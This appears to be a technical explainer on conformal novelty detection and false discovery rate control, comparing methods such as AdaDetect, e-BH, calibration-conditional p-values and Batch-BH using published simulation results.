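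Conformal p-values depend on one another only through the calibration set, and Bates and colleagues proved that this dependence does not push the FDR above α if λ is a fixed multiple of 1/(n + 1). *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general bound that explains why. Each inlier adds at most the average of α(1 − λ)/(1 + C) to the FDR, where C is the number of other inliers with p-values at or above λ. Let B be the chance that an inlier's p-value is at least λ, given the calibration set. For a given B, the average of 1/(1 + C) is at most 1/(m0 × B), where m0 is the number of inliers. The average of 1/B over calibration sets is 1/(1 − λ), which cancels the factor 1 − λ. Each inlier therefore adds at most α/m0, so the FDR is at most α.

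Conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate better than exact ones when scores are correlated. Marandon and colleagues simulated scores that all shared a random component, with 10% anomalies and a target rate of α = 0.20. When the shared component was large, Storey's correction with exact p-values had a false discovery rate substantially above the target. With conformal p-values, the rate stayed within the target and power was higher, because the shared component moved the calibration and batch scores together.

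### Calibrating on all the normal data

A split forces the detector and the calibration set to compete for normal inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Anomaly Detection with Cross-Conformal p-Values*, adapted several resampling methods that avoid this:

- Cross-validation divides the normal data into k folds and trains k detectors, each with one fold left out. Each detector scores the fold it did not train on, so every normal input yields a calibration score.
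- Leave-one-out calibration does the same with one input per fold, which requires as many detectors as there are normal inputs.
- Bootstrap calibration trains each detector on a random sample drawn with replacement, then scores the inputs that the sample missed.

A final detector trained on all the normal data can score the new inputs. The "plus" versions instead keep all the detectors from cross-validation and combine their scores for each new input, for example by taking the median. With 200 normal inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101 with an even split between training and calibration, and 1/201 with cross-validation, which also trains each detector on more data.

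Hennhöfer and Preisach compared these methods with a single split on ten data sets, using an Isolation Forest, BH at α = 0.20 and batches with 10% anomalies. They left out the bootstrap version because its calibration size depends on more settings. The table shows power for the versions with a final detector.

| Data set | Single split | Cross-validation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 0.315 | 0.666 | 0.756 |
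| Ionosphere | 0.046 | 0.089 | 0.152 |
| Breast | 0.787 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Cardio | 0.285 | 0.298 | 0.298 |
| Musk | 0.259 | 0.249 | 0.185 |
| Thyroid | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.114 |
| Gamma | 0.180 | 0.180 | Not run |
| Shuttle | 0.981 | 0.981 | Not run |
| Mammography | 0.150 | 0.135 | Not run |
| Fraud | 0.666 | 0.677 | Not run |

Cross-validation clearly increased power on three of the four smallest data sets. On the larger ones, it made little difference and sometimes reduced power. It can still make results more consistent. On the fraud data, the median version cut the standard deviation of power from 0.103 to 0.013.

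These methods lose the exact guarantee. Each calibration score comes from a detector trained without that input, while a new input's score comes from a different detector or from the median of several detectors' scores. The scores are therefore not strictly exchangeable, and the versions with a final detector also rely on the detector changing little when some training data are missing. No one has shown that the p-values satisfy PRDS in general. In every test of these methods, the average FDR stayed between 5% and about 18%, below the 20% target, but the tests covered only ten data sets and one detector.

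### Training on the batch itself

A detector trained only on normal data has to guess which departures from normal matter. The batch contains examples of the actual anomalies, although nobody has labelled them. AdaDetect, the method that Marandon and colleagues proposed, learns from these examples in four steps:

1. Divide the normal data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train a classifier to tell the training part from a mixed group, which contains the calibration inputs and the whole batch.
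3. Use the classifier's estimated probability that an input belongs to the mixed group as its anomaly score.
4. Compute conformal p-values from the calibration scores and apply BH.

In one demonstration, the normal data are handwritten 4s and the batch contains 4s and 9s. Only the mixed group contains 9s, so a good classifier gives the 9s high scores.

The calibration inputs have to be in the mixed group. If the team instead trained the classifier to separate all the normal data from the batch, a flexible classifier could memorise which group each input came from and score every batch input above every calibration input. All the p-values would then equal 1/(n + 1), and BH would usually flag the whole batch.

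AdaDetect rules this out with a symmetry condition, which requires that shuffling the inputs within the mixed group not change the trained classifier. Swapping a calibration input with an inlier from the batch then only swaps their scores. Memorisation raises both scores equally, so the ranking argument behind conformal p-values still holds. Marandon and colleagues proved that the p-values satisfy PRDS and that the FDR is at most α times the share of inliers, however poor the classifier is.

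The normal inputs in the mixed group dilute the anomalies, but they do not change the ideal ranking. Let r be how many times more common an input's features are among anomalies than among inliers. Ranking inputs by r gives the best power. The classifier instead learns how much more common the features are in the mixed group than in the normal data, which is

1 − γ + γr

where γ is the share of anomalies in the mixed group. This rises with r, so the order is the same.

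Dilution makes the pattern harder to learn. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 50 anomalies in a batch of 1,000, γ is 2.5%. Features 100 times more common among anomalies than among normal inputs are then about 3.5 times more common in the mixed group. With one anomaly instead of 50, they are only 1.05 times more common, a difference a classifier can hardly detect in 2,000 inputs. A larger calibration part allows smaller p-values but adds dilution. Marandon and colleagues recommend making it the same size as the batch when there are at least that many normal inputs.

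Independent comparisons differ on whether AdaDetect increases power. In *Derandomized novelty detection with FDR control via conformal e-values*, Bashari, Epstein and colleagues (2023) often found more power with AdaDetect than with detectors trained only on normal data. Their main simulations used 2,000 normal inputs and a batch of 1,000 with 100 anomalies. In *Full conformal novelty detection*, Lee, Popov and Ren (2026) found that AdaDetect had the least power in their main comparison, which used only 150 normal inputs in 50 dimensions and batches with 10 to 80 anomalies. The smaller samples probably explain much of the difference, although the two teams also simulated different kinds of anomalies.

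### Using known anomalies

Some teams have a set of labelled anomalies from past incidents. The simplest way to use them is to train an ordinary classifier on normal inputs and known anomalies, freeze it, and calibrate it on held-out normal inputs. The usual guarantee applies because the calibration step is the same for any frozen detector.

Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, also use the known anomalies to reweight the p-values. In its basic form, the method compares each input with both groups:

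1. Compute the usual p-value against held-out normal inputs.
2. Compute a second p-value against held-out known anomalies, using a detector trained on other known anomalies. This value is small if the input looks unlike them.
3. Divide the first p-value by the second.
4. Compute the same ratio for the calibration inputs, and rank the new input's ratio among them to get the final p-value.

Suppose two inputs both have a first p-value of 0.02. One resembles the known anomalies and has a second p-value of 0.50, so its ratio is 0.04. The other does not resemble them and has a second p-value of 0.05, so its ratio is 0.40. The input that resembles the known anomalies therefore gets the smaller final p-value. Step 4 is necessary because the ratio is not a valid p-value. The method can also choose automatically among several detectors and classifiers.

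The final p-values depend on one another in a more complicated way than ordinary conformal p-values do. Liang and colleagues therefore prove FDR control with conditional calibration, which adjusts each input's threshold to account for the dependence. Bashari and colleagues say this requires a great deal of computation.

Using known anomalies can reduce power if new ones are different. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) simulated this by making half of the labelled anomalies increasingly unlike those in the batch. Integrative p-values performed well when the difference was small. As it grew, their power fell below that of ordinary conformal p-values, which don't use the labelled anomalies. A classifier trained on the same labels was less affected when Sun and colleagues combined it with their own method.

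### Using time, place or group

Anomalies often cluster; network attacks, for example, may be concentrated in a few hours of the day. An operator would like to flag inputs more readily in those hours, but choosing the hours after seeing the p-values can invalidate the FDR guarantee. Sun and colleagues' method learns where the anomalies are from the batch itself and still controls the FDR. It needs an additional set of normal inputs, called the mirror set, as large as the batch.

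1. Pair each batch input with a mirror input, and compute a conformal p-value for both.
2. Estimate how common anomalies are at each time, place or group, and give each pair a weight that is higher where they are more common.
3. Divide both p-values in the pair by this weight.
4. For a threshold t, count the pairs in which the batch input has the smaller weighted p-value and it is at most t. Call this number R. Count the pairs in which the same is true of the mirror input, and call this number V.
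5. Find the largest t for which (1 + V)/R is at most α, and flag the R batch inputs.

If a batch input is an inlier, it and its mirror input are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the smaller value. The number of mirror inputs below the threshold therefore estimates the number of false alarms. If 60 batch inputs and 2 mirror inputs fall below the threshold, the estimated false share is (2 + 1)/60, or 5%, where the added 1 is part of the estimate's formula. Swapping the two inputs in a pair must not change the weights, since they could otherwise favour the batch input.

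Sun and colleagues tested the method on CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic, using the hour of day as side information. Each batch had 1,000 attacks and either 8,000 to 10,000 or 24,000 to 26,000 benign records. At α = 0.05, the method detected more attacks than AdaDetect did with the same kind of classifier, and the gain was larger when attacks were rarer. But the data set's creators launched the attacks on a schedule, so the hour may be less informative in real traffic.

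Because of the added one in step 5, the method flags either no inputs or at least 1/α inputs, which is 20 at α = 0.05, so it is unsuitable for batches with only a few anomalies. The main theorem also assumes that normal inputs have the same distribution at every time or place, which fails if normal traffic differs between night and day. A weaker version of the theorem requires only that each normal input be interchangeable with its own partner, so the operator could pair inputs from the same hour.

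### E-values

Some methods produce p-values whose dependence is too complicated for BH, a problem that e-values avoid. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the input is an inlier, so a large e-value is evidence of an anomaly. By Markov's inequality, an inlier's e-value is 1/α or more with probability at most α, so it is 20 or more at most 5% of the time.

The e-BH procedure adapts BH to e-values. The operator sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the inputs with the k largest e-values.

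The proof of FDR control takes only a few lines. Suppose that e-BH flags R inputs. Each flagged inlier adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value is at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/m times its e-value. An inlier's expected e-value is at most 1, so each inlier adds at most α/m on average, and

FDR ≤ α × m0/m

The argument only adds up averages, so it holds for any dependence between the e-values.

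A conformal e-value comes from the lowest cut-off at which BH's estimated false share is still at most α. If V calibration inputs score at or above this cut-off, then

e = (n + 1)/(1 + V) if the input scores at or above the cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

In the worked batch, seven calibration scores and four batch scores are at or above this cut-off, so the estimated false share is 8/200 × 10/4, or 10%. Each of the four inputs gets an e-value of 200/8 = 25, and the others get zero. The e-BH threshold for four flags is 10/(0.10 × 4), which is also 25, so e-BH flags the same four inputs as BH. With one split and one detector, these e-values don't increase power, but they are useful because an average of e-values is still an e-value.

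### Averaging over several splits

The split of the normal data into training and calibration parts is random, and a different split can lead to different alarms. The derandomised method of Bashari and colleagues repeats the analysis with K random splits, averages each input's K e-values and applies e-BH to the averages. It works with both ordinary split calibration and AdaDetect.

Simply averaging e-values across splits would lose many flags. If an input in the worked batch had an e-value of 25 in one split and zero in another, its average of 12.5 would be below the threshold. Bashari and colleagues therefore use a stricter cut-off within each split, usually at α/10, so that inputs that pass get larger e-values.

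The simulations used an α of 0.10, with 1,000 inputs in the batch and 1,000 in the calibration set. An input that outscores the whole calibration set gets an e-value of 1,001 for that split, provided that fewer than 100 inputs do so. If e-BH flags 80 inputs, its threshold is 1,000/(0.10 × 80) = 125, so an input has to do this in only two of ten splits. If it flags 20, the threshold is 500 and the input has to do this in five. The method therefore works best when there are many clear anomalies.

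In simulations with strong anomalies, derandomised AdaDetect with ten splits caught more anomalies than AdaDetect with one split, and its alarms varied less between repeated analyses of the same data. It caught fewer when the anomalies were weak. The FDR stayed below the target in both cases. In one setting with strong anomalies, derandomised AdaDetect's power rose as the number of splits increased from 1 to 30, but with only one split its power was lower than AdaDetect's.

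The average can also give more weight to better detectors, as long as the weights don't depend on which inputs came from the calibration set and which from the batch. On four real data sets with detectors of varying quality, weighting each detector by how well it separated the highest scores from the rest led to more detections than weighting them equally.

### Full-conformal detection

Full-conformal detection uses every normal input for both training and calibration instead of splitting the normal data. In the simplest version that Lee and colleagues studied, the team pools the normal data with the batch, trains one detector on the pool without labels, and scores every input in the pool. Each batch input's p-value compares its score with the scores of all n normal inputs. As in AdaDetect, the training treats the normal inputs and the batch alike, so BH still controls the FDR.

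The drawback is that the detector also trains on the anomalies. An Isolation Forest can tolerate some contamination, but other detectors may treat the anomalies as normal. A leave-one-out version scores each input with a detector that did not train on it, which requires training n + m detectors.

Full-conformal detection has the greatest advantage when normal data are scarce. Lee and colleagues simulated 150 normal inputs and batches of 50 or 200, of which 20% or 40% were anomalies, with α = 0.10. Full-conformal detection had more power than split calibration and AdaDetect at every strength of anomaly. This is partly because a larger calibration set lowers the minimum number of inputs BH can flag, if it flags any. For a batch of 200, that minimum is 27 when an even split leaves 75 normal inputs for calibration, and 14 when all 150 are used.

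A more flexible version trains a separate detector for each batch input and can choose the best type of detector for that input. Its p-values may not satisfy PRDS, and Lee and colleagues give an example in which BH exceeds its target. They therefore use e-BH, which is valid but often has less power. To recover some of that power, they consider the n + 1 cases in which the input trades places with a normal input or stays where it is. These cases are equally likely for an inlier, so Lee and colleagues can calculate how far to raise the e-value without pushing its average across the cases above 1.

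They tested this version on prompts to language models, with 2,000 benign prompts as normal data and batches of 80 benign and 20 malicious prompts. At target false discovery rates from 0.10 to 0.40, it generally caught more malicious prompts than split calibration, even when they chose the best detector for split calibration in hindsight. The 20% share of malicious prompts is much higher than most deployed systems would see, and it makes every method look more powerful.

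### Data, guarantees and costs

The guarantees in the table apply on average over calibration sets and assume that the normal data and the batch's inliers are exchangeable.

| Method | Data needed beyond normal inputs and the batch's p-values | FDR guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH with one split | None | Proved | One detector, trained once |
| Storey's correction | None | Proved for conformal p-values from one split | Almost none |
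| Cross-validation or leave-one-out | None | No exact guarantee; within target in tests | From k detectors to one per normal input, trained once |
| AdaDetect | The batch's raw inputs | Proved | One classifier per batch |
| Integrative p-values | Labelled anomalies | Proved with conditional calibration | High for each batch |
| Structure-adaptive testing | Time, place or group, and a mirror set as large as the batch | Proved | One or more detectors, plus weights for each batch |
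| Derandomised detection | None, or the raw batch if used with AdaDetect | Proved with e-BH | K times the cost of one split |
| Full-conformal, shared detector | The batch's raw inputs | Proved with BH | One detector per batch, or n + m with leave-one-out |
| Full-conformal, separate detectors | The batch's raw inputs | Proved with e-BH but not with BH | At least one detector per batch input |

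## What does the guarantee promise a team with one calibration set?

BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below α on average over all the calibration sets a team could have drawn. A deployed system usually reuses one set. If that set has too few high scores, p-values are too small in every later batch, and the share of false alarms can stay above α for as long as the team uses the set. Screening more batches doesn't average out the error, because every batch shares it.

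Bates and colleagues give the example of a company that acquires an expensive set of clean data to build a detector. The ordinary guarantee, which they call marginal, holds on average across companies with different data sets, but some of those companies will have a false discovery rate above α.

### How far one calibration set can be off

With 100 calibration inputs, a p-value threshold of 0.10 flags any input that scores above the tenth-highest calibration score. The per-input false-alarm rate is the share of all inliers that score above that score, so it depends on how high that score happens to be in the team's calibration set.

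For a randomly drawn calibration input, the share of inliers that score higher is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate therefore has the same distribution as the tenth smallest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. In general, for n independent calibration inputs without ties and a threshold t,

false-alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)t⌋

The mean of this Beta distribution is ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most t, as the ordinary guarantee requires. Its spread shows how much the false positive rate varies between calibration sets of the same size.

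| Calibration inputs | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate is over 1.5 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.030 | 5.5% |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.007 | Below 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 22% |
| 1,600 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 3.3% |

With n calibration inputs and a threshold of t, the false-alarm rate has a relative standard deviation of roughly 1/√(nt), so strict thresholds need far more data. If BH flags about 50 of 10,000 inputs at an α of 0.10, its threshold is 0.0005. Even with 10,000 calibration inputs, the relative standard deviation at that threshold is about 45%.

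Tests that combine many p-values can be much less reliable. Bates and colleagues calculated that Fisher's combination test, run at a nominal 5% on large batches three times the size of the calibration set, has an error rate of at least 71.7% for the worst 10% of calibration sets.

### P-values that allow for an unlucky calibration set

Bates and colleagues propose calibration-conditional p-values, which are larger than ordinary ones to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The team chooses a tolerance δ. For at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets, an inlier's adjusted p-value is at or below t with probability at most t, for every t at once. With a δ of 0.10, this bound fails for at most one calibration set in ten. The bound has to hold for every t because the BH threshold depends on the p-values.

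The adjustment has three steps:

1. Consider n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. The ith smallest represents the actual false-alarm rate at the threshold i/(n + 1).
2. Choose limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sorted number is at or below its limit.
3. Replace each p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ, and leave a p-value of 1 unchanged.

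If all the limits hold for the team's calibration set, an inlier gets an adjusted p-value of bᵢ or less with probability at most bᵢ. The limits depend only on n and δ, so they work for any detector.

Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of independent inputs are independent, so the basic proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applies. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, the average false discovery proportion over future batches is at most α times the share of inliers. Fisher's test also becomes valid for those sets.

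The limits also give an upper bound on the share of inliers that will score above any cut-off on the raw score. These bounds hold for all cut-offs at once, so an operator can compare them before choosing a cut-off.

### The Simes and Monte Carlo adjustments

A simple way to set the limits is to add the same margin to every p-value. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a δ of 0.10, a standard inequality gives a margin of about 0.039. This is far too large for BH, which relies on p-values well below 0.01.

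The Simes adjustment uses tighter limits for small p-values and looser ones for large p-values, which rarely lead to flags anyway. Its limits are

bᵢ = 1 − [δ × (n − i + 1)(n − i)…(n − i − k + 2) / (n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1))]^(1/k)

where Bates and colleagues recommend k = n/2. For i = 1, the two products cancel, so the smallest possible p-value becomes

b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n) ≈ 2 ln(1/δ)/n

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.10, this is 1 − 0.1^0.002, or about 0.0046. The formula gives these values for other inputs:

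| Calibration scores at least as high | Ordinary p-value | Simes-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0046 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.0101 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0170 |
| 24 | 0.025 | 0.0377 |
| 49 | 0.050 | 0.072 |

The Simes adjustment raises the smallest p-value more than fourfold and a p-value of 0.05 by less than half. More calibration data shrinks the increase, but a p-value of 0.05 still rises by about 39% however large the set is.

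The Monte Carlo adjustment avoids this permanent drawback. At each point, it uses the lower of the Simes limit and a limit from large-sample theory. The large-sample limits are tighter for moderately small p-values. A computer simulates many sets of n random numbers and tunes the large-sample limits until the combined limits hold in a share 1 − δ of the sets. This takes a few seconds for 10,000 calibration inputs. When n is 1,000, the result is nearly the same as the Simes adjustment for the smallest p-values.

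### The price in power

Hennhöfer and Preisach compared ordinary and Simes-adjusted p-values in simulations with 400 calibration sets of each size. Each batch had 1,000 inputs, including 50 anomalies, and α was 0.10. Scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for inliers and 3 for anomalies. For each calibration set, they estimated the false discovery rate by averaging over 512 batches.

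With 1,000 calibration inputs, ordinary BH had a rate above 10% for 31% of the sets. The adjustment reduced this to at most 2%, but it also removed nearly all the power:

| P-values used with BH | Power, 1,000 calibration inputs | Power, 5,000 calibration inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.557 | 0.608 |
| Adjusted, δ = 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.515 |
| Adjusted, δ = 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.481 |
| Adjusted, δ = 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.424 |

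The main reason is that a larger minimum p-value raises the minimum number of inputs BH can flag if it flags any. With 1,000 calibration inputs, that minimum is ten for ordinary p-values and 46 for adjusted ones with a δ of 0.10. BH can flag exactly 46 only if all of them outscore every calibration input, and the batch has only 50 anomalies. At a δ of 0.05 the minimum is 60, so the anomalies alone can never reach it. With 5,000 calibration inputs and a δ of 0.10, the minimum is again ten.

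For the anomalies alone to reach the minimum, a team needs roughly

n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) × m/(α × m1)

calibration inputs. At a δ of 0.10, this is 4.6 times the ordinary requirement. With 50 anomalies among 10,000 inputs and an α of 0.05, it rises from 3,999 to about 18,400.

Hennhöfer and Preisach found a similar loss of power on their eight real data sets, with three detectors, five anomalies per batch of 100 and an α of 0.10. With 2,000 calibration inputs, ordinary BH exceeded its target for 37% of calibration sets in the median combination of data set and detector. The Simes adjustment with a δ of 0.10 reduced this to at most 5% for every combination, but median power fell from 0.103 to 0.007. The detectors kept at least half their power only on Shuttle, where they separate anomalies almost perfectly.

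Bates and colleagues found smaller losses on some data sets. They used the Monte Carlo adjustment with δ = 0.10, an Isolation Forest, and BH with Storey's correction at α = 0.20. A tenth of the simulated teams had a false discovery rate at or above the 90th percentile shown here.

| Data set | FDR at 90th percentile, ordinary | FDR at 90th percentile, adjusted | Mean power, ordinary | Mean power, adjusted |
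|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.981 | 0.980 |
| KDDCup99 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 0.754 | 0.684 |
| Credit card | 0.228 | 0.202 | 0.679 | 0.611 |
| Digits | 0.266 | 0.173 | 0.417 | 0.096 |
| Mammography | 0.286 | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.059 |
| Cover | 0.297 | 0.148 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Their conditions were easier than those in Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests. Anomalies made up 10% of each batch and α was twice as high, so about 230 calibration inputs were enough for the anomalies to reach the minimum, compared with about 920 in the other tests. Even so, the adjustment removed most of the power on Digits and Mammography, where the detector was weaker.

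The adjustment reduces power less if the team only needs to know which groups of inputs contain anomalies. Bates and colleagues divided inputs into groups of ten, combined the p-values in each group with Fisher's test, and applied BH with Storey's correction to the groups at an α of 0.10. Half the inputs in each affected group were anomalies. On Digits, the adjustment reduced power from 0.968 to 0.814. Testing groups could suit a team that investigates user accounts or sessions rather than single inputs, provided that anomalies cluster in them.

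### How many of today's alarms could be false?

Calibration-conditional p-values limit the average share of false alarms over future batches. The share in any single batch varies by chance and can exceed that limit, even with a good calibration set.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the false discovery proportion itself. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every p-value threshold at once, so a reviewer can choose a threshold after seeing the results.

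The method uses the fact that the ranks of exchangeable scores have the same joint distribution for every detector and data set, which means that a computer can simulate them:

1. Draw n + m random numbers. Treat n of them as calibration scores and m as a batch with no anomalies, and compute the conformal p-values.
2. At each threshold t, find the share of p-values at or below t, subtract t, and divide by √(t(1 − t)). Record the largest result over a chosen range of thresholds, such as 0.01 to 0.99.
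3. Repeat this many times, and find a value T that the recorded maximum exceeds in only a share δ of simulations.
4. Take m × (t + T√(t(1 − t))) as the limit on false alarms at threshold t. Below the chosen range, use the limit from its lower end.
5. Divide the limit by the number of real inputs flagged at that threshold.

This method's p-values use a random number between 0 and 1 where the usual formula adds 1. A small correction for the number of simulations makes the guarantee exact, no matter how few the team runs.

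The scaling in step 2 matters because the number of false alarms varies less at strict thresholds. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) gives an earlier bound that adds the same margin at every threshold. In a batch of 1,000, a margin of 0.05 would allow for 50 extra false alarms even at a threshold where only one is likely.

Song and colleagues tighten the limits further by comparing thresholds. Suppose 60 inputs pass a strict threshold, where the limit is 12 false alarms. A looser threshold adds five alarms and has a limit of 20. Even if all five are false, the total is at most 12 + 5 = 17, so the limit at the looser threshold falls to 17. A second refinement uses the number of large p-values to bound the number of inliers in the batch, which helps most when anomalies are common.

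The bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 simulated batches, above the target of 90%. Each batch had 1,000 inputs, 10% of them anomalies, and was tested with 1,000 calibration inputs. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at the one the reviewer uses.

Song and colleagues also tested what happens when an analyst chooses α after seeing the results. Using data on how strongly drugs bind to their targets, they ran BH at an α of 0.05 and raised it in steps of 0.05 until it selected at least 5% of the candidates. The false discovery proportion often exceeded the final α but stayed below their bound. Part of this gap would remain even if α were fixed in advance, because the false discovery proportion of a single batch can exceed α. But raising α until enough inputs are selected also removes the guarantee that the proportion is at most α on average.

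The 90% probability is over random draws of both the calibration set and the batch, so the bound may hold in fewer than 90% of batches for a team that keeps using one calibration set. With an overall failure rate of 10%, the bound could fail in half of all batches for up to a fifth of calibration sets.

### Is the least convincing alarm worth investigating?

Many of the alarms near the cut-off can be false even when the false discovery rate is low. If a batch contains 90 obvious anomalies, an operator could flag all of them plus ten inliers and still have a false discovery proportion of 10%. Gao, Roquain and Xiang (2026) call these false alarms free-riders in *Conformal novelty detection with false discovery rate control at the boundary*.

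They show the problem with CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, treating animals as normal and vehicles as anomalies. Each batch had 500 animals and 500 vehicles, and the calibration set had 2,000 animals. With an α of 0.20, the false discovery rate is at most 10%, because half the batch is normal. In one batch, BH flagged 497 images. Of the 20 flagged images closest to the cut-off, 11 were animals.

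The boundary false discovery rate is the probability that the lowest-scoring alarm is false, counted as zero if there are no alarms. It helps a reviewer who works down a ranked list and wants to know whether the last alarm is worth checking. In 2024, Jake Soloff, Daniel Xiang and William Fithian proposed controlling it with the support-line procedure, which stops at the rank k where the p-value is furthest below BH's threshold of αk/m. The procedure therefore never flags more inputs than BH at the same α.

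This works because the p-values are closer together where a larger share of them come from anomalies. If every input were an inlier, the sorted p-values would be about 1/m apart. Where they are ten times closer together than that, only about one in ten comes from an inlier. The support-line procedure stops roughly where the gaps become wider than α/m.

The original proof assumes independent, continuous p-values, and Gao and colleagues show that the procedure can fail with conformal p-values. Suppose every anomaly outscores all the inliers and every calibration input. If an inlier also outscores every calibration input, it gets the same p-value as the anomalies, so the procedure flags it too. With 900 inliers in the batch and 2,000 calibration inputs, the chance that at least one inlier does so is 900/2,900, or 31%, even if α is 0.10.

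Gao and colleagues proved that the excess is at most m0/(n + 1), where m0 is the number of inliers. Running the procedure at α − m/(n + 1) instead of α therefore restores control. In the worked batch of ten, with 199 calibration inputs and an α of 0.10, the uncorrected procedure flags the same four inputs as BH. At the corrected level of 0.10 − 10/200 = 0.05, the procedure flags only the highest-scoring input.

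This correction needs a large calibration set. If n + 1 is at most m/α, the corrected level is zero or negative and the procedure flags nothing. Bonferroni has almost the same requirement. In the photograph experiment, m/(n + 1) is about 0.50 and α is 0.20, so the corrected procedure would flag nothing.

To reduce the requirement, Gao and colleagues apply the corrected procedure to a random sample of s inputs from the batch, at level α − s/(n + 1). The lowest score flagged in the sample becomes the cut-off for the whole batch. With 100 of the 1,000 photographs, the level is 0.15. The guarantee still holds, but the cut-off depends on which inputs are drawn. Taking the median number of flags over several samples gives steadier results, but the proven limit doubles and requires stronger assumptions.

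Sampling is less suitable when anomalies are rare. If 50 of 10,000 inputs are anomalies, a sample of 100 contains none about 60% of the time. The main experiments by Gao and colleagues all used batches with at least 20% anomalies, so they don't show how well the method would work at the rates typical of input screening.

If a higher score always makes an input more likely to be an anomaly, the lowest-scoring alarm is the one most likely to be false. Control at the boundary then extends to every alarm, and the ordinary false discovery rate is also at most α. Gao and colleagues doubt that real scores meet this condition exactly. For example, a detector might give its most extreme scores to a rare kind of normal input, which could make the top alarm less trustworthy than the last. *Generalized Boundary FDR Control under Arbitrary Dependence* (2026) extends the error rate from the last alarm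 to the k least convincing ones, for tests with any kind of dependence.

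## What happens to the guarantee when batches keep arriving?

BH at level α keeps the false discovery rate of each batch at or below α, but the rate over all batches together can exceed α. Suppose an operator screens 100 batches at α = 0.05, and 95 of them contain no anomalies. With a suitable calibration size, each clean batch has exactly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, so the 95 batches yield at least 4.75 false alarms on average. If the other five batches contain four anomalies each and BH flags them all, there are 20 true alarms. False alarms then make up at least 4.75/24.75, or about 19%, of the expected total.

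The actual share is closer to a quarter, because a clean batch can yield several false alarms and the five batches with anomalies yield some too. If all 100 batches were clean and independent, the FDR over the whole run would be 99.4%.

### Why the errors add up

Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, simulated 3,000 inputs and ran BH at α = 0.05 on batches of 10, 100 or 1,000. Inlier scores averaged 0 and anomaly scores averaged 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. With batches of 10 and 100, the FDR over all 3,000 inputs was far above 5% when anomalies were fairly rare. With batches of 1,000, it could be at most 15%, because the FDR over several batches can't exceed the sum of their separate FDRs, and there were only three batches, each with an FDR of at most 5%.

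If 3,000 inputs arrive in batches of ten and 1% are anomalies, a detector using BH's lowest threshold, 0.005, would flag roughly 15 of the 2,970 inliers and 20 of the 30 anomalies. About 43% of those alarms would be false.

Krönert, Célisse and Hattab (2023), in *FDR control for Online Anomaly Detection*, found the same effect with ten batches of 100. At α = 0.10, the FDR over all 1,000 inputs was more than 20%. Their analysis also explains the excess. BH flags an inlier if its p-value is at most αK/m, where K is the number of alarms the batch would have if that p-value were zero. On average, K is about one more than the actual number of alarms (1.0 to 1.2 more in their simulations). A batch that averages A alarms therefore has about α(A + 1) false ones, and

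false share of all alarms ≈ α(1 + 1/A)

The extra term is negligible if batches average 20 alarms. If they average one alarm, the false share is about twice α.

### Batch-BH

Zrnic and colleagues' solution, Batch-BH, still runs BH on each batch but changes the level according to earlier results. It keeps a running estimate of the false share:

estimate = sum over batches of [level × R⁺ / (R⁺ + alarms in all other batches)]

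Here R⁺ is the largest number of alarms BH could have raised in the batch if one p-value had been zero. It is usually one more than the actual number. Each batch's level is therefore weighted roughly by the batch's share of all alarms.

The operator also decides how quickly to release the total budget α. For all but the smallest batches, Zrnic and colleagues release half for the first batch and the rest for the second. The next level is then

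next level = (budget released − estimate) × (m + alarms so far)/m

The last factor allows for the worst case, in which BH flags the whole next batch. With α = 0.05 and batches of 100, a run might look like this:

| Batch | Level for BH | Alarms | R⁺ | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 4 | 5 | 0.0250 |
| 2 | 0.0260 | 0 | 1 | 0.0302 |
| 3 | 0.0206 | 6 | 7 | 0.0268 |
| 4 | 0.0255 | | | |

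The quiet second batch uses up some of the budget, so the level falls. The six alarms in the third batch reduce the weight of the earlier batches, and the level rises again.

This release schedule is risky when most batches are clean. If the first two batches raise no alarms, the estimate equals α, the next level is zero, and Batch-BH can never flag a valid conformal p-value after that. In the opening example, with the batches in random order, this would happen about 86% of the time.

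A slower schedule, with shares proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, keeps the level above zero. But after 99 batches without an alarm, the level has fallen to about 0.000003. BH can flag any input at that level only if the team has at least 329,000 calibration inputs.

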